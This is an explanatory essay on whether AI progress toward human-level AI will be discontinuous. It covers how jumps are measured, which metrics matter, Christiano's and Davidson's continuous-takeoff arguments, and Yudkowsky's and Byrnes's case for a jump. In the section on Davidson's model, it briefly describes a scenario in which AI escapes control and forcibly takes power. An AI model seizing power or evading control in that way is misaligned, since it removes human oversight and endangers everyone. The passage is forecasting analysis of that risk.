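# Discontinuities in AI Progress: Deployment, Capability and the Choice of Metric

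## What counts as a discontinuity, and on which measure

A discontinuity in AI progress is a sudden advance much larger than people would have expected from past progress. AI risk researchers disagree about whether such a jump will produce human-level AI, meaning AI that can do essentially all human cognitive work at a competitive cost. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the field's earliest writers, thinks that big, hard-to-foresee insights could dramatically improve AI systems. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, expects steadier progress, in which a slightly worse system comes before any very powerful one. The blog post *continuous takeoff is a bad name* treats these two as typical of the "discontinuous" and "continuous" camps.

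Part of the disagreement is about what to measure. The arrival of human-level AI could cause a jump in the ability of the best system, the number of systems at work, the computing hardware they occupy or their effect on the economy, and these need not move together. A company could copy last month's program onto a hundred thousand idle machines overnight, greatly increasing the number of working systems without improving the best one. A much better program might also stay inside a laboratory for half a year with no visible effect on anyone's income.

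### How to size a jump

A widely used definition comes from AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), in which a small research group looked through the history of technology for precedents. It defines a discontinuity as abrupt progress far above what one would have expected by extrapolation, and it measures the size in years: how early did the advance come, compared with the date on which the old trend would have delivered it? As a formula:

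size in years = (new value − last value) ÷ past yearly rate − years elapsed

Suppose a measure stood at 600 units five years ago and had been rising by two units a year. A new development now takes it to 800. The gain is 200 units, or 100 years of progress at the old rate. Five years have passed, so the discontinuity is 95 years.

Suppose nothing improves for a century and then a century's worth of expected progress comes all at once. Because of the subtraction at the end, the formula gives zero, even if the jump startles the people living through it.

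AI Impacts reports only discontinuities of at least ten years, calling those of up to a hundred years moderate and anything above that large. These thresholds suit ships and bridges better than AI, where people argue over months. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* estimates from a graph that Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview gained about 8 points in two months on a company index that had been rising by some 15.5 points a year. By the formula, that is roughly four months ahead of trend. Measuring in years at the old rate also makes a given jump count for less when the old rate was high. If a quantity already grows tenfold every year, a sudden hundredfold gain counts as only two years of progress. The size of a discontinuity therefore shows how surprising the jump was, but is a poor guide to how much the world has changed.

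The size of a discontinuity also depends on which trend one assumes. Suppose a score is 10, 20, 40 and 80 in four successive years, then 320 in the fifth. If the trend is exponential, the score doubles every year, so the rise from 80 to 320 is two years of progress in one and puts the score one year ahead. If the trend is a straight line at the latest rate, 40 points a year, the gain of 240 points is six years of progress and puts the score five years ahead. If the line instead uses the average rate over the first four years, about 23 points a year, the score is a little over nine years ahead.

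No choice of trend is neutral, so researchers have to rely on conventions. AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* treats trends as linear or exponential unless they are very clearly something else, and favors exponential in doubtful cases, which would give one year for the score above. It requires at least two earlier data points. It keeps the old trend after one surprising point and starts a new, faster one only when a second follows. These judgment calls can change the result greatly. The nineteenth-century steamship *Great Eastern* was about 400 years ahead of an exponential trend in ship size but only 11 or 13 years ahead of a hyperbolic one, in which the growth rate keeps rising.

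The same ambiguity affects current AI data. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted eight kinds of curve to four measures of AI ability. On three of the measures, two separate straight lines, one for older models and one for newer ones, fit best overall, but several upward-bending curves also fit well on any single measure. The progress expected in the following year therefore depended on the choice of curve. AI Impacts addresses this problem by calling a discontinuity "robust" only when a researcher judges that it clearly departs from an established trend, because a new point that misses a line drawn through sparse or noisy data is not very surprising.

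Mathematical continuity has little to do with the dispute over discontinuities in AI progress. An S-shaped curve is continuous, yet very hard to extrapolate before it bends. Each step of an even staircase is a discontinuity, but anyone who has seen the first few can forecast the rest. *Continuous takeoff is a bad name* therefore proposes dropping the word "continuous" and asking how closely future AI progress will resemble past AI progress. This seems to describe the dispute accurately, and it fits the AI Impacts definition, which is also about extrapolation.

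The formula doesn't work when the past rate is zero. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* gives the example of Xootr scooters, whose worldwide number presumably went from zero to one on the first day of production. By the formula, that was infinitely many years of progress. Every measure that starts at zero has such a moment, so AI Impacts sets these cases aside and looks at broader measures that already have a history, such as the number of scooters of all kinds, or miles of transport per dollar. Similarly, measuring the cost of getting a given piece of office work done, by people or machines, avoids the problem that comes with counting human-level AI systems.

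The problem also arises, less obviously, with test results. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, distinguishes the score a system reaches at a fixed cost from the cost of reaching a fixed score. The latter is finite only if the system can reach that score. A chart of this cost would therefore begin abruptly when a system first reached the score, even if scores at a fixed cost had been rising slowly for years.

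### Jumps, accelerations and fast change

People who call AI progress "discontinuous" or "fast" may mean a jump in level, an acceleration, or simply a lot of change in little time. If an index of AI ability has been rising by 6 points a year, a jump in level might add 8 points at once, after which the index goes back to gaining 6 a year. An acceleration might raise the yearly gain to 14 with no sudden step. After one year, the index has gained 14 points in either case. After three years, it has gained 26 with the jump and 42 with the acceleration.

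The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines scores on many AI tests into a single number. Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, first appeared in September 2024. Epoch AI estimates that the frontier has gained 14 ECI points a year since then, compared with 6 a year for non-reasoning models. It found both a one-off jump and a trend two to three times as steep.

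A single new model can rarely show whether AI progress has taken a one-time step or begun a sustained acceleration. Soon after Mythos Preview appeared, the commentator Benjamin Todd pointed out in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that Anthropic might have increased its training computation by an unusually large amount. Gains in ability would then have arrived early, and the company could not have kept increasing computation at that rate. More evidence was available by November 2026. According to Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, public models alone were still consistent with a single step, but data on unreleased models were not.

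The blog post *More on disambiguating "discontinuity"* argues that the speed of change in calendar time is also distinct from whether the change is discontinuous. A quantity that keeps doubling every month, as it has for years, stays on trend but grows about a thousandfold in ten months, leaving people little time to react. In the example of the 600 units, by contrast, there is an enormous break from trend, but the field moves so slowly that there may be no hurry.

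Whether progress looks discontinuous also depends on whether it is plotted against time or against inputs. Google DeepMind's safety plan, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), assumes that general AI capabilities will scale fairly smoothly with computation, research effort and data, but explicitly not with calendar time. If AI systems took over much of AI research, research effort would surge, and capabilities might jump within months while staying on trend for the effort that went in. Two observers could then agree on the facts but disagree about whether progress was continuous, because one measured it against effort and the other against time. Smooth scaling with inputs is useful for safety only if safety checks speed up too. Google DeepMind accepts this and expects AI to do a good deal of the safety planning and monitoring.

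### Four families of measure

One invention affects many measures. For a cotton gin, a machine that removes the seeds from cotton, AI Impacts lists, among others, the amount cleaned per minute in a laboratory, the amount cleaned per worker per day in use, the cost of producing a dollar's worth of ginned cotton, the number of injuries and the number of gins in existence. Eli Whitney's gin seems to have put output per worker 10 to 25 years ahead of trend, but AI Impacts doubts that it caused a large discontinuity in cost. For AI, the candidate measures fall into four families.

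The **number of systems** running, together with the amount of work they do, makes up deployment scale. Anthropic had more than 30,000 AI agents doing research and engineering on its internal platform at the same time, according to Infobae's *Anthropic plantea tres mediciones para saber qué tan rápido avanza la IA* (2026). Software is easy to copy, so the count can rise within hours if there are free machines to run the copies.

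**Hardware use** covers how much computing hardware exists and what it is used for. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), a modelling paper on agreements to restrain AI, models installed computing capacity as doubling every six months and divides it between customer services, research on capabilities and research on safety. The total can grow smoothly while the shares change within hours. A related idea is the hardware overhang, meaning existing hardware that could run far more AI, or better AI, as soon as suitable software exists. Todd guesses that the world's computing capacity could do the work of about 100 million people with the abilities of GPT-5, an OpenAI model from 2025.

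**Capability measures** track what a system can do, usually as judged by tests. Examples include the ECI and METR's time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that an AI completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. Epoch AI plots the logarithm of the time horizon, so a straight line on its chart means exponential growth in hours. Plotting the data this way involves choosing between a linear and an exponential reading before looking for a jump.

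**Economic or social effect.** Todd's favourite measure is revenue, because he thinks it is the hardest to game. By his figures, the combined revenue of frontier AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8-fold in early 2026. Broader measures, such as gross world product (the total output of the world economy in a year), can show a quite different pattern. *A "slow takeoff" might still look fast* argues that AI may have no major effect on the whole economy until late in its development. If AI accounts for 1% of output and doubles every year while everything else stays constant, the economy grows by 1% in the first year and by 39% in the seventh, even though AI's own growth rate never changes.

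The measures in these families can be divided into technical measures, which track a physical or test quantity, and value measures, which track what buyers or society gain. Nuclear weapons, for instance, made a huge jump in energy released per unit of weight, but no clear jump in explosive power per dollar.

The families affect one another, though a change in one seldom produces an equal change in another. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, the pace of capability progress depends on the square root of research computation, so four times the computation yields twice the pace. If research computation suddenly quadrupled in such a model, capability would start rising twice as fast from its existing level, without a jump. A jump in level on one measure would therefore show up as an acceleration on another.

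Having more AI workers does not simply amount to having more capable ones, either. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, distinguishes the share of AI research tasks that AI can perform at all from the research output per unit of computation on those tasks. Gains in output per unit of computation resemble population growth. Standard economic models of research merge the two measures, and Tadepalli objects that this implies enough first-year computer science students could do better research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. The objection is persuasive for research but weaker for work like answering customers' letters, where volume matters more. In that kind of work, a jump in the number of AI workers could matter a great deal without any jump in capability.

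Effective compute, a common measure that falls between hardware and capability, is the computation used in training, adjusted upward for better algorithms. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) calculates it by multiplying the number of arithmetic operations in training by a factor that rises as algorithms improve. If a company finds a method that needs a third of the operations for the same result, and uses as much computation as before, it triples its effective compute without buying more chips.

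Nobody observes the multiplier directly. *My picture of the present in AI* guesses that better algorithms account for perhaps 60% or 80% of overall AI progress, and Tadepalli reports that estimates of how fast algorithmic efficiency improves differ by a factor of ten. An apparent jump in effective compute may therefore come more from the estimate than from a change in the AI. Tadepalli also uses "effective compute" to mean the hardware that runs AI researchers multiplied by their efficiency, which is a count of workers and is unrelated to training.

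### Why the answer matters

Whether progress is discontinuous matters most immediately because it affects how much warning developers get. If capability stays close to trend, they can extrapolate and build tests and safeguards before they need them. Google DeepMind's plan relies on this, though it tolerates occasional surprises if they affect narrow skills and do not take a model from incapable to reliable in one step. AI Impacts suggests that if a large jump is likely, research should shift from predicting when present trends will reach human level to finding ways to prepare or get warning. *More on disambiguating "discontinuity"* notes that smooth progress could also be dangerous, because people might get used to slow, steady change and fail to notice how far it had gone, whereas a sharp break would at least serve as an alarm, though perhaps too late.

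The answer also affects whether one company or government could gain a lead that no rival could challenge. A jump at human-level AI or just before it would favour whoever made it, but a jump some years earlier would matter much less because others would have time to catch up. Even without a jump, a developer might gain such a lead by keeping its work secret for a few months, if progress is fast in calendar time.

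Some plans for AI safety concentrate on a single event, when someone first puts a human-level system to work. AI Impacts thinks that such an important event arguably requires a large discontinuity on some measure. Where precautions should go depends on which measure jumps. If capability jumps, the critical moment is the first use of the new system, or even the last stage of its training. If only the number of copies in use can jump, the critical moment is the decision to run a great many of them, which a company can make at any time after the first release.

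## The case for continuous progress

People who expect steady progress towards human-level AI usually begin by pointing out that very few other technologies have made large jumps. They then argue that competition would close most gaps before a jump could happen. Both arguments are compatible with very fast progress.

### Why AI would need a special reason

Katja Grace and her colleagues at AI Impacts ask how often technologies in general make large jumps, and then whether something about AI makes a jump more likely than usual. Large jumps are rare. In *Discontinuous progress in history*, Grace (2020) examined 37 technological trends and found ten events that clearly added more than a century's worth of progress at once. The group also examined eleven arguments for treating AI as an exception and found none convincing, though it still considers the question open.

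Many of the eleven arguments run into the same problem. If a feature of AI is supposed to cause a jump, and many other technologies share it, history should contain many jumps. For example, some people suspect that intelligence rests on one simple principle, and that whoever finds it will leap ahead. But many past inventions were also simple, and large jumps have been rare. Anyone who expects a jump for this reason has to show that intelligence is unusually simple even compared with other inventions.

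AI Impacts answers the objection that AI is too new for past trends to apply by turning to broader measures, as it does for scooters. New technologies sometimes start high on some measure. The first aeroplane was about 40 feet wide, and its builders had not worked up to that width from machines the size of an albatross. AI might likewise start high on a measure that matters much more than width. But people have usually pursued an important result by other means already. An AI with a wholly new skill that could transform the economy would also cause a jump in an older measure, such as the ability to turn resources into profit, and jumps in measures like that are rare.

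The base rate is less reassuring than it sounds. Hardly any single advance causes a large jump, but ten did across the 37 trends, so a technology has a fair chance of seeing one at some point in its history. The base rate also comes mostly from things like ships, bridges and explosives, so evidence about AI itself should be able to override it. AI Impacts accepts this, writing that a substantial recent jump on an AI measure people had been trying to improve would lead its researchers to expect more jumps. They had heard that AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned several board games by playing against itself, was a jump in the ability to play many games with one system, but they did not investigate.

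### Why a slightly worse system should come first

Jumps are rare in the historical record. Christiano offered an explanation in his 2018 essay "Takeoff speeds", which Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) debated section by section.

Christiano argued that a somewhat worse version of any very powerful AI is easier to build, so it will probably exist earlier, and that this worse version would have almost as large an effect on the world. If both premises are true, the most powerful systems will appear in a world that AI has already transformed. Christiano called this "slow takeoff" and defined it by the growth of world output. The name is a little misleading, because he was arguing that AI would have large effects sooner than his opponents thought.

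Financial incentives are the main reason to expect continuous progress. Suppose a company could raise $10 billion to train a system capable of taking over the world. Christiano argues that six months earlier, someone would almost certainly have found it worthwhile to spend half as much on a system that could merely transform the world, because they would have earned six months of enormous profits. Governments that want a military advantage have a similar incentive to spend less and get it earlier. When many well-funded groups are looking for such opportunities, a large gap between what AI does and what it could do with a bit more effort should not last long.

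Christiano applies this reasoning to several supposed causes of a jump. If the ability to learn any task is very valuable, developers will put up with slow or expensive systems to get it early, so the first systems that have it will be weak. Before anyone builds an AI that is great at improving itself, someone will build one that is mediocre at it. The huge gap between chimpanzees and humans does not persuade him to expect a jump in AI either, because evolution did not select chimpanzees for usefulness.

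This argument depends on how hard people are already trying. DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo greatly surpassed earlier programs in the mid-2010s. Christiano attributes the jump to Go programming passing from individual programmers to a large laboratory, and he thinks it amounted to only a few years of progress anyway. In 2021, he estimated that the world was spending around $10 billion a year on AI research and development, and he expected this to reach something like trillions before AI could transform everything. With that much already being spent, nobody could advance the whole field as abruptly as DeepMind had advanced Go. He conceded that his view would move closer to Yudkowsky's if the world had spent only $100 billion on AI in all of history and then spent $1 trillion in a single year.

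Yudkowsky's main objection is that a system with nearly all the right ingredients may have almost none of the effect. He points out that a year before Bitcoin, no cryptocurrency with 95% of its ideas was handling a tenth as many transactions. Bitcoin may not be the best example, since a currency is useful largely because other people use it. His example of a nuclear reactor is harder to dismiss. If each neutron in a chain reaction leads on average to 0.999 new ones, the reaction shrinks about 22,000-fold over 10,000 generations, while at 1.001 it grows by about the same factor. The two reactors are almost identical, and engineers might build one an hour after the other. If AI that improves AI has a threshold like this, a slightly worse version would still come first, but it would give hardly any warning.

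Christiano's answer is that people are already improving AI. A reactor just below the threshold produces almost nothing, whereas AI research would continue at the pace people set. He treats total progress as the sum of a human part and a faster-growing AI part, and sees no reason why the AI part should suddenly be thousands of times faster than the human part when it overtakes it. He guesses that AI's impact would then take about a year to double, rather than weeks. This is a good answer if human and AI contributions add together, but a much weaker one if AI can contribute very little until it can do the whole job.

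### Why value should be smoother than performance

AI Impacts also argues that even if some level of performance is suddenly much more useful, measures of value should rise more smoothly than technical measures. In its example, existing guns fire at 100 metres per second. Extra speed makes a gun only slightly more useful, except that a gun firing just above 500 metres per second is a hundred times as useful as one firing just below. Manufacturers would then be willing to spend up to nearly a hundred times as much to make the fast gun, and would start selling it as soon as they could make it at that cost. Gun speed would jump from 100 to 500 metres per second, but buyers would be paying nearly a hundred times the price for a hundred times the usefulness.

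Suppose an ordinary gun costs $100 and gives its owner $110 worth of use, while a fast gun gives $11,000 worth. As long as the fast gun costs $20,000 to make, nobody buys it. When the cost has fallen to $10,000, it gives $1.10 of use per dollar, the same as the ordinary gun. If the cost then falls by a tenth every year, value per dollar rises by about 11% a year. The technical measure has jumped fivefold, while value per dollar has only started to grow faster.

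AI Impacts presents this as a theoretical argument and does not know how well history supports it. Nuclear weapons seem to fit the argument, because their power per dollar did not clearly jump. According to Grace, the Manhattan Project cost about $23 billion in 2018 dollars.

If the first AI that can do a job costs nearly as much to run as the worker it replaces, employers gain little at first, and their gains grow as running costs fall. However, Tom Davidson, who modelled the approach to human-level AI for the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, expected AI to be cheaper than people at most tasks as soon as it could do them. He based this on an estimate in his full *Takeoff speeds report* that renting enough chips to match the computation of a human brain would cost about $10 an hour.

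If he is right, running costs will not absorb the gain. Development costs might, because competing companies could spend up to their entire expected profit. But the gun argument is weaker for AI, because a developer pays for training once and can then run any number of copies, whereas a gun maker pays for every gun. The total gain, net of development spending, might still rise smoothly while the cost of a particular piece of office work fell sharply.

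### Two thresholds

A steadily improving boat becomes much more useful on the day it can first reach the next island. AI could similarly improve for years with little effect, then become very valuable once it crosses some threshold. AI Impacts answers this objection about payoff thresholds with the gun argument, which is that people who badly want to reach the island will build an expensive long-range boat early.

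Thresholds can cause jumps on technical measures. Grace describes how aeroplanes needed a range of about 1,600 miles before their speed could affect the record for crossing the Atlantic. The Wright brothers' first plane had a top speed of around 30 miles per hour, about the same as the average speed of the record-holding liner in 1909. By 1919, when a plane first crossed nonstop, it was about four times as fast as the record liner. Years of gradual gains in speed therefore showed up in the Atlantic record all at once. The crossing is weak evidence of a jump in value, because the plane was a modified bomber carrying two men and no passenger service followed immediately.

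A jump like this need not be a surprise, either. Grace notes that intercontinental missiles also had to reach a minimum range, and that someone following rocket progress could plausibly have predicted the resulting jump in speed. For AI, this would mean tracking the abilities that a valuable use requires, as well as the value of that use.

AI might be a special case among technologies with payoff thresholds because it competes with people, and technologies rarely overtake something as common and important as human workers. An AI might earn almost nothing while it is slightly worse than a person, then take over most of the work once it is slightly better. AI Impacts doubts that there is a single level to overtake, because people differ a lot in skill and an AI will be better than any particular person at some tasks and worse at others. Employers can use it for just the tasks it does well.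 AI Impacts would reconsider if people turned out to differ very little in some ability that matters almost everywhere.

Some skills are hard to separate from the rest of a job. A self-driving car has to handle every part of driving acceptably before it can replace a driver, and by then it may be much better than people at noticing bicycles. Drivers cannot use a computer's fast reactions while steering by hand, so cyclists' safety could jump when self-driving cars become common. Navigation will not jump in the same way, because drivers already use computers to find their way.

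Davidson raises a related problem for whole offices. The tasks in a job depend on each other, and companies arrange them for one person who knows the context. Reorganising a business around a machine that does a fifth of the work typically takes decades. If AI went from doing a fifth of all tasks to doing all of them in a few years, companies would not have time to reorganise, and much of the benefit might not arrive until AI could do entire jobs. Davidson still expects some partial automation first. Even so, the human-competition threshold looks more plausible for economic effects than AI Impacts suggests. It remains less plausible for capability, which can improve steadily even if companies don't reorganise.

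### When competition would fail to smooth things out

Gun makers will spend heavily to build a gun that fires at 500 metres per second only if they know what it would be worth. According to Grace, by the time people understood that nuclear weapons were possible, it was already well worth developing them on a huge scale. A surprising discovery in AI could also turn out to be cheap compared with its value, because nobody would have competed to reach it and driven up the cost.

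Secrecy could produce a surprise for everyone except the developer. One company might improve its systems steadily for six months while its rivals, unaware of its progress, saw no reason to spend more. When it released the result, outsiders would see six months of progress in a day. In his exchange with Christiano, Yudkowsky goes further and expects a large gap between prototypes and products to be normal. He imagines a company that has the technology to make a true self-driving car but destroys the world some years before regulators would have approved the car for sale. On this view, Christiano's slightly worse systems may exist without ever having their large effects.

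People may also underinvest in something they know to be valuable. Christiano himself thinks a sudden takeoff is very likely if people refuse to use AI to speed up AI research for reasons unrelated to its abilities and then become willing. As of late 2026, that path looks unlikely because Anthropic alone is running tens of thousands of agents on research and engineering. The same thing could still happen in medicine or construction, where rules may hold back capable systems for years and then change.

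### How continuous progress could be fast

When AI helps develop better AI, progress can speed up along a smooth curve. AI Impacts says that this would not strictly be a discontinuity, because each step would be only a little faster than the last, but that it could look much like one to people living through it.

Christiano has discussed a version in which AI research achieves a doubling in 12 months, the next in 6 and the next in 3. If the pattern continued, any number of doublings would take less than 24 months in total. In practice, some physical limit would end the series. Although each doubling would follow the same rule, most would fall in the last few weeks before that limit.

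Whether each doubling of AI quality comes faster than the last depends on how quickly research becomes harder. Suppose AI does all the research, and doubling its quality also doubles the amount of research it does in a month. If the next doubling requires one and a half times as much research as the last, it takes three quarters as long. If it requires three times as much, it takes one and a half times as long. AI Impacts points out that positive feedback loops are common and very rarely go fast and far enough to dominate everything else. It asks for quantitative models that would show why AI should be different.

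Davidson built such a model in 2023. He defined the length of takeoff as the time between AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks and AI that could readily automate all of them, weighting tasks by what people earned from them in 2020. "Readily" means that organisations could profitably make the necessary changes within a year if they made it a priority. The definition also requires enough hardware to replace everyone doing those tasks. Davidson chose 20% because one big success, such as driving, might account for 5%, while at 50% AI might already have transformed the economy. He estimated that automating 20% would add roughly $10 trillion a year to world output.

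He then asked how much more effective compute it would take to train AI that can do all of the work than AI that can do a fifth of it. His central guess was 10,000 times as much, though he thought anything from 10 times to 100 million times plausible. The gap would be small if automating part of a job is nearly as hard as automating all of it, and large if AI remains much better at some tasks than at others, since it could then do a fifth of the work long before it could do the rest.

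How quickly developers cross the gap depends on three factors, which multiply together:

effective compute in the largest training run = quality of algorithms × computation per dollar × dollars spent

Davidson first counted only human research and investment. Effective compute would grow about fivefold a year at the start, then about two and a half times a year once developers could no longer claim a larger share of the world's AI chips. At the average rate of roughly threefold a year, it would take eight years to grow by a factor of 10,000. It took about twelve years in a more detailed simulation that included some bottlenecks missing from the simple estimate.

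Next, Davidson let AI do some of the research on algorithms and chips. If AI takes over a fifth of this research and the researchers move to the remaining four fifths, each remaining task gets 1.25 times as many people (1 ÷ 0.8). His conservative guess was that AI would make research about 1.3 times as fast at the start of takeoff. His figure was 1.8 if AI had already automated two fifths of the research. Faster research leads to more capable AI, which automates more tasks and speeds up research again. AI also makes the economy grow faster, which provides more money for training. With these effects included, takeoff took about five years instead of twelve.

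Davidson also ran the model many times with randomly drawn inputs to reflect his uncertainty, and the median takeoff time came down to about three years. Part of the reason is that a very large gap is impossible if human-level AI is fairly easy to train. He also allowed for the possibility that AI research is easier to automate than other work. Takeoff lasted less than ten months in a tenth of the runs and more than twelve years in another tenth.

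The median results show how smooth a fast takeoff could be. Ten years before full automation, the quality of AI algorithms doubles every 2.9 years. Five years before, it doubles every 2.4 years, and two years before, every 1.2 years. One year before, it doubles about every ten weeks.

Even if progress had no sudden kinks, Davidson put the chance of a takeoff lasting less than a year at about 15%, and less than five years at about 60%. His overall estimate for less than a year was about 25%. His adjustments to the model's results included an allowance for kinds of discontinuity it cannot represent. If training human-level AI took 100,000 times less computation than his central estimate, he put the chance of a takeoff in under a year at about 40%. He also expected AI to go from human level to far beyond it in less than another year.

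Davidson assumed that capability improves continuously with research effort, so the model cannot be evidence that progress will be continuous. It does show that people who accept this assumption can still reasonably expect a takeoff of a few years or less.

He also distinguished the growth of AI's capabilities from the growth of its effects. If AI remains under control, he expected companies to need around ten years to go from using it for 20% of economic tasks to more than 95%, even though it might become capable of all of them in about three years. If AI escapes control, its effects could grow faster than its capabilities. In an extreme case, regulation would keep its economic impact near zero until it forcibly took power, so its effect on the world would jump even though its capabilities had grown continuously.

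### What has overtaken Davidson's inputs

Davidson's inputs are now out of date. When he wrote, estimates of the AI market ranged from $10 billion to $100 billion a year, and he inferred from this that AI could readily automate less than 1% of cognitive tasks. Todd's figures imply that the revenue of frontier AI companies grew about fifteenfold over 2024 and 2025. Davidson's model gave a median date of 2043 for human-level AI. He expected investment to surge from around 2034, but the surge came roughly a decade early. He also had to guess how much AI helps with AI research, which companies can now measure.

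It is less clear whether takeoff will be shorter than he thought. In his model, if human-level AI is easier to train, the gap tends to be smaller and developers cross it faster. But his shortest takeoffs also relied on companies greatly increasing the share of the world's chips used for the largest training run, and the more they have already increased that share, the less room they have to increase it further.

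Recent progress is also hard to place on a single scale of effective compute. Reasoning models gained a lot from new training methods and from more computation when answering. In Davidson's framework, a new training method can count as an improvement in algorithms, but so could almost any surprise, which makes the assumption of continuity hard to test.

Later models keep the feedback loop but change other parts of the model. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) traces Davidson's method back to a 2020 forecast by Ajeya Cotra, which estimated how much computation it would take to train something like a human brain. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* leaves out hardware growth and holds the computation available for experiments constant. It starts when AI has taken over all AI research, so further research labour comes only from better algorithms. The outcome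 depends partly on how much research speeds up at that point and partly on how much further algorithms can improve.

Forecasters still disagree about how much AI speeds up research before it can do all of it. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) put the full automation of coding three to five years later than the group's previous model, largely because the new model assumed smaller speed-ups before that point. The group has since shortened its forecasts sharply. Christiano's picture of a gradual handover depends on these early speed-ups. If they are small, more of the acceleration has to come at the end, when AI takes over the last of the work holding research back.

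## The case for a jump in capability

Some researchers, most famously Yudkowsky, expect the best AI system to become far more capable within months or even days, without any sudden rise in spending. Steven Byrnes, a physicist who now works on AI safety, makes a more recent and more detailed case in *Foom & Doom 1* (2025). Both expect human-level AI to be followed almost immediately by superintelligence, meaning AI that works things out much better and faster than people in essentially every field. Yudkowsky has emphasized AI improving itself, whereas Byrnes thinks one new kind of algorithm would be enough.

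### Humans and other apes

The oldest argument comes from human evolution. Yudkowsky says chimpanzees have at least 95% of the "brain tech" that humans have, but less than 10% of the effect humans have on the world. Natural selection adds only a few genes at a time, so the change in design between the two must have been small. Yet a brain that evolved for chipping hand axes and outwitting rivals went on to build nuclear power plants, and evolution had no time to redesign it. Yudkowsky concludes that a small change to a mind can add ability in many fields at once. He says he reasoned the same way in his earlier paper *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, where he asked what minimum return on better minds each historical observation implied.

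Christiano replies that evolution never selected chimpanzees for usefulness. His reply relies on the more general claim that traits evolution selects for change smoothly, while other traits can change abruptly. AI developers do select for usefulness, so it should rise smoothly. AI Impacts infers that if someone had bred apes for human-like success, they could probably have produced animals with chimp-sized brains that did human things somewhat badly.

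Yudkowsky grants that a search aimed at general ability would follow a somewhat different path from evolution's. But he objects that Christiano explains away the one known case of general intelligence without saying how design and ability are related instead. That objection seems fair. The human case shows that a small change in design can have enormous effects. But Yudkowsky's argument also requires that developers reach that change before they have built many useful systems of other kinds, and the human case does not show that they will.

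AI Impacts also doubts that individual humans are much cleverer than other apes. Language lets people share inventions, and much of human success may come from groups accumulating knowledge. If so, AI may already have made part of the jump that humans made, because language models are trained on a vast amount of human writing.

Whether the human rise looks fast also depends on the timescale. Yudkowsky points out that humans took about 10,000 years to go from being mediocre at improving their own thinking to being barely able to build AI, which is a very short time for evolution. He translates this into a gap of perhaps a month between AI that is mediocre at improving itself and AI that is great at it. But 10,000 years is hundreds of human generations. Christiano thinks cultural change overtook biological evolution when the two were about equally fast, so he sees the same history as support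 for a gradual handover.

A related argument is that if humans differ from other apes mainly in having bigger brains, then giving an AI more hardware might improve it disproportionately. Brain size also seems to correlate with intelligence among people, and modest differences in intelligence seem to strongly affect who can devise new theories in physics. AI Impacts replies that if extra hardware were such a cheap way to improve AI, developers would already be using huge amounts of it by the time they approached human level. For a jump to happen, the opportunity would have to appear suddenly, for instance because someone had just found the right algorithm.

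### One undiscovered algorithm

Byrnes thinks that such an algorithm exists and that nobody has found it. His evidence is the cortex, the outer layer of the brain, which consists of about 100 million repeating units with roughly six layers each. He regards it as more or less one uniform learning algorithm that starts out knowing nothing. The instructions for building the whole brain also have to fit into a rather small genome. Yet a person can learn to pilot an unfamiliar remote-controlled robot within hours, without any redesign of the brain. The world's eight billion people share essentially one brain design, and any of them can take up a new trade.

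Byrnes thinks large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, lack this core. They get their abilities mainly from imitating human text, and companies make up for the lack with enormous amounts of computation and engineering. He expects the new algorithm to need far less of both. He guesses that one consumer gaming chip could train a human-level AI from scratch and run it at human speed. The training would take about a thousandth of the computation that OpenAI used to train GPT-4 in 2022.

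He estimates that it will take only 0 to 30 person-years of work to get from the new method's first impressive results to superintelligence, which he contrasts with the millions of person-years in the AI Futures Project's "AI 2027" scenario. He expects this to take at most two calendar years, and he does not rule out a single training run doing it within a week. He tentatively expects the method itself to arrive in 5 to 25 years.

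Byrnes explains his difference from most other forecasters with a formula from the philosopher Nick Bostrom:

speed of improvement = effort applied ÷ difficulty of improving the AI

People who expect language models to lead to a fast takeoff usually think that further progress is difficult and getting harder, but that AIs doing AI research will increase the effort faster than the difficulty grows. Byrnes thinks that progress will be easy once someone has the right algorithm, so it will be fast even if nobody increases the effort. In his view, AIs doing AI research would only shorten a period that was already short.

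One objection is that somebody would have found such a valuable algorithm by now. Byrnes concedes that hugely profitable ideas rarely go unused for years, but he names a few that did, including wheels on suitcases and Bitcoin. In 2025 he also compared the search to work on the Riemann hypothesis, a famous mathematics problem that had long remained unsolved despite a million-dollar prize. He argues that a problem that hard can still have a simple answer, because many proofs look elegant once somebody has found them.

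Yudkowsky similarly argues that decisive inventions can come from work that few others are pursuing. The Wright brothers' spending was tiny next to total spending on travelling machines, and the first atomic pile was a small part of military research. Trillions of dollars spent on AI in general would therefore not guarantee that anyone had explored the approach that mattered. Christiano thinks AI is unlikely to have such a neglected approach, because a technique for general problem-solving would also help with the things people already use machine learning for.

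In the most detailed reply to Byrnes, a commenter on his post doubts that a simple idea is quick to develop. The core of a modern language model could be explained in about 30 pages, yet getting from that core to today's systems took many years of research. The first version of a brain-like algorithm would probably be inefficient. Companies with large data centres could run it anyway, so somebody should have an expensive version that automates much of AI research more than a year before anyone can train a superintelligence on a gaming chip. Companies could also combine the new method with language models, which would smooth the transition further.

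Byrnes reasonably asks gradualists what would hold the new method back. It would have to be something that lets a system do impressive work but keeps it below superintelligence through hundreds of person-years of experiments. The commenter answers that early versions might be inefficient, needing a thousand times as much computation as a human brain, and that closing that gap would take time. This is plausible, but only if the inefficient versions work at all.

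Other commenters on *Foom and Doom 1* question whether the cortex contains an unknown algorithm. One thinks that it does roughly what language models do, building a predictive model of the world, and that the parts language models lack lie deeper in the brain. Human-level AI would then be a language model with something added. Another notes that several rival network designs perform about as well as the transformer, the standard design for language models, but not much better. This might mean that most gains come from scale and no better algorithm remains to be found, but a third commenter answers that these designs may all belong to one approach and share its limits.

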